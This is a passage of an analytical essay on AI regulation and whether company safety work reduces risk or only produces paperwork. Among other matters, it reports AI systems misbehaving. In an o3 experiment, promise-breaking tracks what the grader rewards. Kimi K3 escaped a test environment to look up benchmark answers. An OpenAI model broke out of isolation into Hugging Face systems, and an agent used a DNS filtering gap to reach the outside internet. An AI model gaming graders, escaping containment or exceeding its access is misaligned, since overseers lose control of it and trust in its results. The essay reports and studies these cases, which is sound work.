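| Colorado SB 205 (2024) | Developers and business users of AI in decisions on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, with some relief for users with fewer than 50 employees | Impact assessments, a risk-management programme, notices to the people affected |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours |
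| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, as amended) | Developers above the same computing and revenue thresholds | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |

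Whether compliance protects big firms from small ones depends partly on a law's thresholds. High thresholds like SB 53's put most of the costs on incumbents. A start-up that sells software for screening job applicants would probably never come near 10²⁶ operations, and if it did, it would escape SB 53's heaviest duties until its revenue passed half a billion dollars. The same start-up falls under Colorado's law from the beginning.

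Edelman's objection still applies to the AI rules. A developer under SB 53 writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for breaking the promises it makes there, so a cautious legal department has a reason to promise little. Incident reports are harder to reduce to a formality because they depend on whether something has gone wrong, although companies may argue about what counts as an incident.

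### Do safety rules cost billions?

Chau's cost figures come from Will Rinehart, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute. The City Journal article, an attack on the *AI 2027* forecast, puts the cost of complying with existing AI regulation at between $4 billion and $177 billion, and the time a single rule could take a business at up to 1,140 hours.

The top of that range is 44 times the bottom, so it is hard to base a policy on the estimate. The article also concedes that the totals leave out the restrictions AI safety advocates have proposed, and that current laws in California and Europe "govern technology and data, not AI specifically". So the billions are mostly the cost of rules on things like data. They may be a good argument against those rules, but they are very little evidence of the cost of regulating catastrophic risk.

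The 1,140 hours do concern a safety rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed requiring developers of the largest models to report on their training runs, security and safety tests. That is a little over half a working year for one employee, a tiny burden for OpenAI or Google. The article imagines dozens of such regulations applying to tens of thousands of companies, but only a handful of developers train models large enough to fall under this one. The rule was also a strange example of existing regulation, since President Trump had revoked the executive order behind it before *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025.

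### What became of the predicted regime?

The Trump administration soon began dismantling the federal part of Ball's regime. Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term. Ball joined the White House in spring 2025 and helped draft its AI Action Plan. Under the plan, published that July, NIST was to remove references to DEI, misinformation and climate change from the framework. NIST says a revised version is in progress.

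The memo that replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 still requires impact assessments for "high-impact" uses of AI in government. An administration hostile to DEI, and about to issue its order against "woke AI", evidently thought some of this paperwork was worth keeping. Ball had acknowledged that the process might make sense for uses like facial recognition at airports.

Virginia's governor vetoed its bill in March 2025, and Connecticut's failed again that year. Texas passed a law, written by Republicans, that was much weaker than the draft Ball had criticised. It dropped the impact assessments for private companies and requires the state to show intent to prove discrimination, not just a disparate impact. But it still gives a legal defence to companies that follow NIST's guidance, so voluntary guidance acquires legal force, as Ball described.

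By the end of 2025, Colorado was the only one of Ball's four states to have enacted the full set of duties, and it was having trouble putting them into effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed the law "with reservations", and in August 2025 legislators delayed its start from February 2026 to the end of June. That December, Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he singled out Colorado's law, arguing that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to give false answers. In July 2025, however, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation.

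Ball was right about the direction many legislators wanted to take but too pessimistic about how far they would get. He expected state bills to keep coming "likely regardless of who is president", and they did, but governors and a change of president stopped or weakened most of the ones he named. That is difficult to reconcile with the word "permanent" in his title.

### The precedent of trust and safety

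Trust and safety is the closest precedent for AI safety work, since technology companies built up these teams before the law arrived. Casey Newton, who has covered the field for years, traces this history in Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025). Platforms expanded the work after a public backlash that began in 2016. In 2022, the European Union passed the Digital Services Act, which requires them to assess risks and submit to audits. Newton thinks the law has clear benefits, but argues that it helped to turn an idealistic effort into "a dull compliance regime" in which lawyers check boxes. Companies concentrated on satisfying Europe and relaxed in the United States, where the law required less of them.

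This is good evidence that regulation breeds compliance work, especially since Newton wants *more* trust and safety. But it fits badly with the idea that such departments entrench themselves. Meta, Google and Microsoft repeatedly laid off staff, and Meta loosened its rules on hate speech. At the profession's annual conference in July 2025, Newton waited in vain for anyone senior to protest publicly. Staff told him they feared for their jobs and, because of threats, for their safety. A bureaucracy as powerful as accelerationists claim would presumably have resisted more.

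Newton relies on reporting and conversations, and doesn't try to separate the effect of the European law from other causes. He also blames pressure from American conservatives, hearings in the House of Representatives and Elon Musk's cuts at X, an example Mark Zuckerberg followed more cautiously at Meta. Some of the work that survived wasn't paperwork, since staff were building age checks and systems to detect grooming in response to new child-safety laws. Many staff told Newton that their daily work had barely changed.

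The cuts may also have done harm. Platformer cites an NBC report that accounts on X were posting hundreds of advertisements an hour for child sexual abuse material after the company cut ties with a vendor that had helped detect it. X said it would use its own technology instead. Newton fears that trust and safety will come to resemble human resources, a department that claims to serve people while mainly protecting the company from lawsuits.

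## Do safety teams at AI companies reduce risk or produce paperwork?

Edelman's concept of symbolic compliance suggests asking whether a safety team's work measures an outcome, whether it changes a product or a decision, and whether it would exist without a legal demand. Much of the diversity paperwork that sociologists studied does badly on all three tests. The work of AI safety teams is more mixed, partly because it includes laboratory experiments and security engineering as well as long reports.

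### An experiment on o3

AI companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever gets high scores. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception.

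1. They took early and late snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training.
2. They trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other learned the reverse.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the job.

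The early snapshot broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late snapshot, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. During training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

OpenAI never sold these snapshots, and the promise experiment covers a single training run. But the experiment measures behaviour, and its result is unwelcome to OpenAI because it implicates the method behind the company's best models. Neither California's nor New York's law requires anything like it. There is less evidence that the experiment changed a product, since the paper doesn't report that OpenAI altered one. In later training guidelines, OpenAI tells teams to repair faulty training tasks and track whether models notice that they are being tested, but the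 experiment may not have influenced those instructions.

### Moonshot's missing hacking data

The Chinese company Moonshot did change a product. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

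| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, released version | 81% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open rival | 85.7% |

The cuts were a real safety measure with a modest effect. They doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. An attacker who wanted a model slightly better at hacking could download DeepSeek's.

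Moonshot said it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models can do, but it was also under pressure. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that British and American government testers had found in July that K3 helped with offensive hacking "without pushback". In August, K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Embarrassment over K3's behavior may have led Moonshot to act where a law would otherwise have been needed.

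### OpenAI stops training

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI research model got past its isolation controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It had also rated an unreleased model, Astra, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the company's policy had committed it to pausing at that risk level.

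That policy is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and most of it dates from 2023, before California or New York had a law on catastrophic AI risk. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the "Frontier Governance Framework" (OpenAI, 2026), to show how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code. OpenAI said that the older framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. The promise that led to a pause was in the older, voluntary framework. By then California could fine companies for breaking their published safety commitments, so the law may have made OpenAI more careful, but it didn't create the commitment.

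A second pause followed in September. An agent in training, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses, and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), monitoring software detected the agent within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

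OpenAI already had a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as writing, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The document also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to do so. Only the second assumption was true. This gives critics a strong example of paperwork that certified something untrue, although a vaguer document would have made it harder to see what had gone wrong.

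OpenAI responded with more engineering and more documents. It added two independent barriers between training and the internet, and a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That control would have helped only a little in September, because most of the delay came after a person had started looking.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague must write a dissenting report on each safety case, and any senior reviewer, including the head of safety, can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time. This process is bureaucratic, but unlike a diversity statement attached to a software fix, it can stop the company's most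 valuable work.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", which suggests that the first ones may fall short. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) sketches a case covering deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it is supervised. Højmark's results show why such a case is hard to make. If a model adjusts its behavior to what it predicts a grader will favor, good test scores are weak evidence that it is safe.

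*OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (The Next Web) reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds 20 per cent to computing costs. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in late September the company also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had other reasons to look responsible, including a planned stock market listing and angry lawmakers. It was also short of computing power, and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan that month. Although the delays were real, these other reasons make it harder to credit the safety staff with all of them.

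### Critics inside the safety movement

Some safety advocates compared this work to corporate image-making before Andreessen did. *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post by Adam Scholl on the forum LessWrong, begins with a small butterfly reserve that the oil company Chevron kept and advertised. Scholl feared that AI companies would use the word "safety" in the same way. His comparison is very close to the ESG one, except that he wanted more real safety work.

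In a 2024 paper also called *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues combined each model's results on general tests into one ability score, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, including scores on TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A company could therefore build a more capable model, as it meant to do anyway, and present the higher benchmark score as progress on safety.

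The paper's criticism of the benchmarks of its time was good, but it didn't apply to all of them. On one of them, a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous. Some of the same researchers then built a better test of honesty, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. Larger models weren't more honest, even though they knew more. Højmark's experiment also avoids the problem identified in 2024, because the fault it measures got worse as training went on.

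The critics have a stronger case against safety reports. In August, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report when it argued that it didn't need to pause. Outsiders can't easily check such arguments. The evaluation group METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this was to avoid helping other AI developers. That is a sensible reason, but the public still has to rely on METR's word. METR had at least negotiated the right to disclose the redactions. Anthropic has since promised, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

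Company frameworks are vague about when a pause should end. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, found that outside the security of model weights, the frameworks set almost no numerical conditions for resuming work. They usually require risk to be "reduced to an acceptable level", which lets a company decide afterwards what is acceptable. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's safety advisory group only makes recommendations about safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject its advice.

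David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. One resignation can't settle who is right, but few people were better placed than Robinson to know whether the reports reflected what the company did. The same month, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio and accelerationists both think these companies shouldn't be employing people who prioritize safety, though for opposite reasons.

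### Have the teams entrenched themselves?

Hanania's account of personnel offices predicts that a safety team, once established, will gain power and become hard to remove. But OpenAI disbanded two in 2024. It had founded the first, the Superalignment team, in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and had promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In October OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more powerful AI.

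The departures of 2026 also fit the prediction poorly. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Officials building an empire don't normally resign and denounce it. As with the cuts to trust and safety, management seems to have had more power than the safety staff.

A weaker version of the prediction still holds. Individual teams have been fragile, but safety procedures have multiplied, and OpenAI's new reviews may well outlast the people who designed them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers twelve company frameworks that followed a 2024 summit in Seoul, and lawmakers have since begun to build these frameworks into reporting requirements. Once the law requires a procedure, a company can't drop it just because it no longer works. So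 far, though, OpenAI has added its procedures after its models broke out of their restrictions, which is a better reason than institutional inertia.

### Was progress slowing?

Chau's scientific objection rests partly on a forecast about AI progress. "Progress is slowing, not accelerating", he wrote in City Journal in 2025, though it had not "hit a wall". He argued that research fields follow an S-curve, in which fast early gains taper off, and that AI might already be past the steep part.

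He borrowed a more exact version from the economist Robin Hanson. It assumes that the computing power required for different tasks follows a log-normal distribution, so its logarithm forms a bell curve. If available computing power grows exponentially, its logarithm rises steadily, and AI moves across the bell curve at a constant speed. The number of tasks that become possible each year therefore rises until AI can do half of all tasks, then falls. The model predicts a slowdown only if AI can already do more than half of all tasks, and Chau offered little evidence that it can.

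The forecast was wrong. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual reasoning puzzles, in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). One benchmark can mislead, but in September OpenAI also used about 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. METR's researchers state their view in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

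Chau had a narrower point about scaling, in his essay on progressive groups, where he expected ever larger models to bring smaller gains. This holds up better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was discussing pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures:

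| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was by far the best at predicting text, but o1 and o3, which had far more reinforcement learning, were more capable. As Chau predicted, anyone who expected pre-training alone to deliver would have been disappointed, but he was wrong to treat this as a limit on the whole field. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

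Kaplan also says that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. If California counts operations the same way, these models fall below its threshold and SB 53 doesn't require a report on each of them. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. A law that uses training compute to identify the most dangerous models may increasingly fail to cover them.

### Washington and the word "woke"

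In the first year of Trump's second term, his AI adviser David Sacks, a venture capitalist, dismissed the groups warning of catastrophe as a "Doomer Industrial Complex". By June 2026 the administration had issued an order on the cyber risks of frontier models. It had renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, but the center continued to test models. In July 2026 it tested Kimi K3 with its British counterpart.

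Officials had come to accept that AI could be a serious security threat, but not that companies should slow down. In September Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

The Trump administration was much less tolerant of a company that set its own limits. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no interest in such uses but insisted on unrestricted access. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected an ultimatum in February 2026, Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and wrote that he would never let "a radical left, woke company" dictate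 how the military fights, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Trump called the company "woke" in a post about its limits on military use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had come closer to applying the word to the limits themselves. In January, the Associated Press reported, he said he wanted military AI free of "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications" and that the Pentagon's AI "will not be woke". In 2024, critics had used the word for a chatbot that drew racially diverse Nazis. Two years later, it also covered a refusal to build autonomous weapons, which has nothing to do with diversity.

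The dispute also bears on whether safety limits exist only because of law. No statute required Anthropic's limits, and the government punished the company for keeping them. Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that could stop military contractors from using Claude. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California called this "unlawful retaliation" in August. A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the military considered authorised and necessary.
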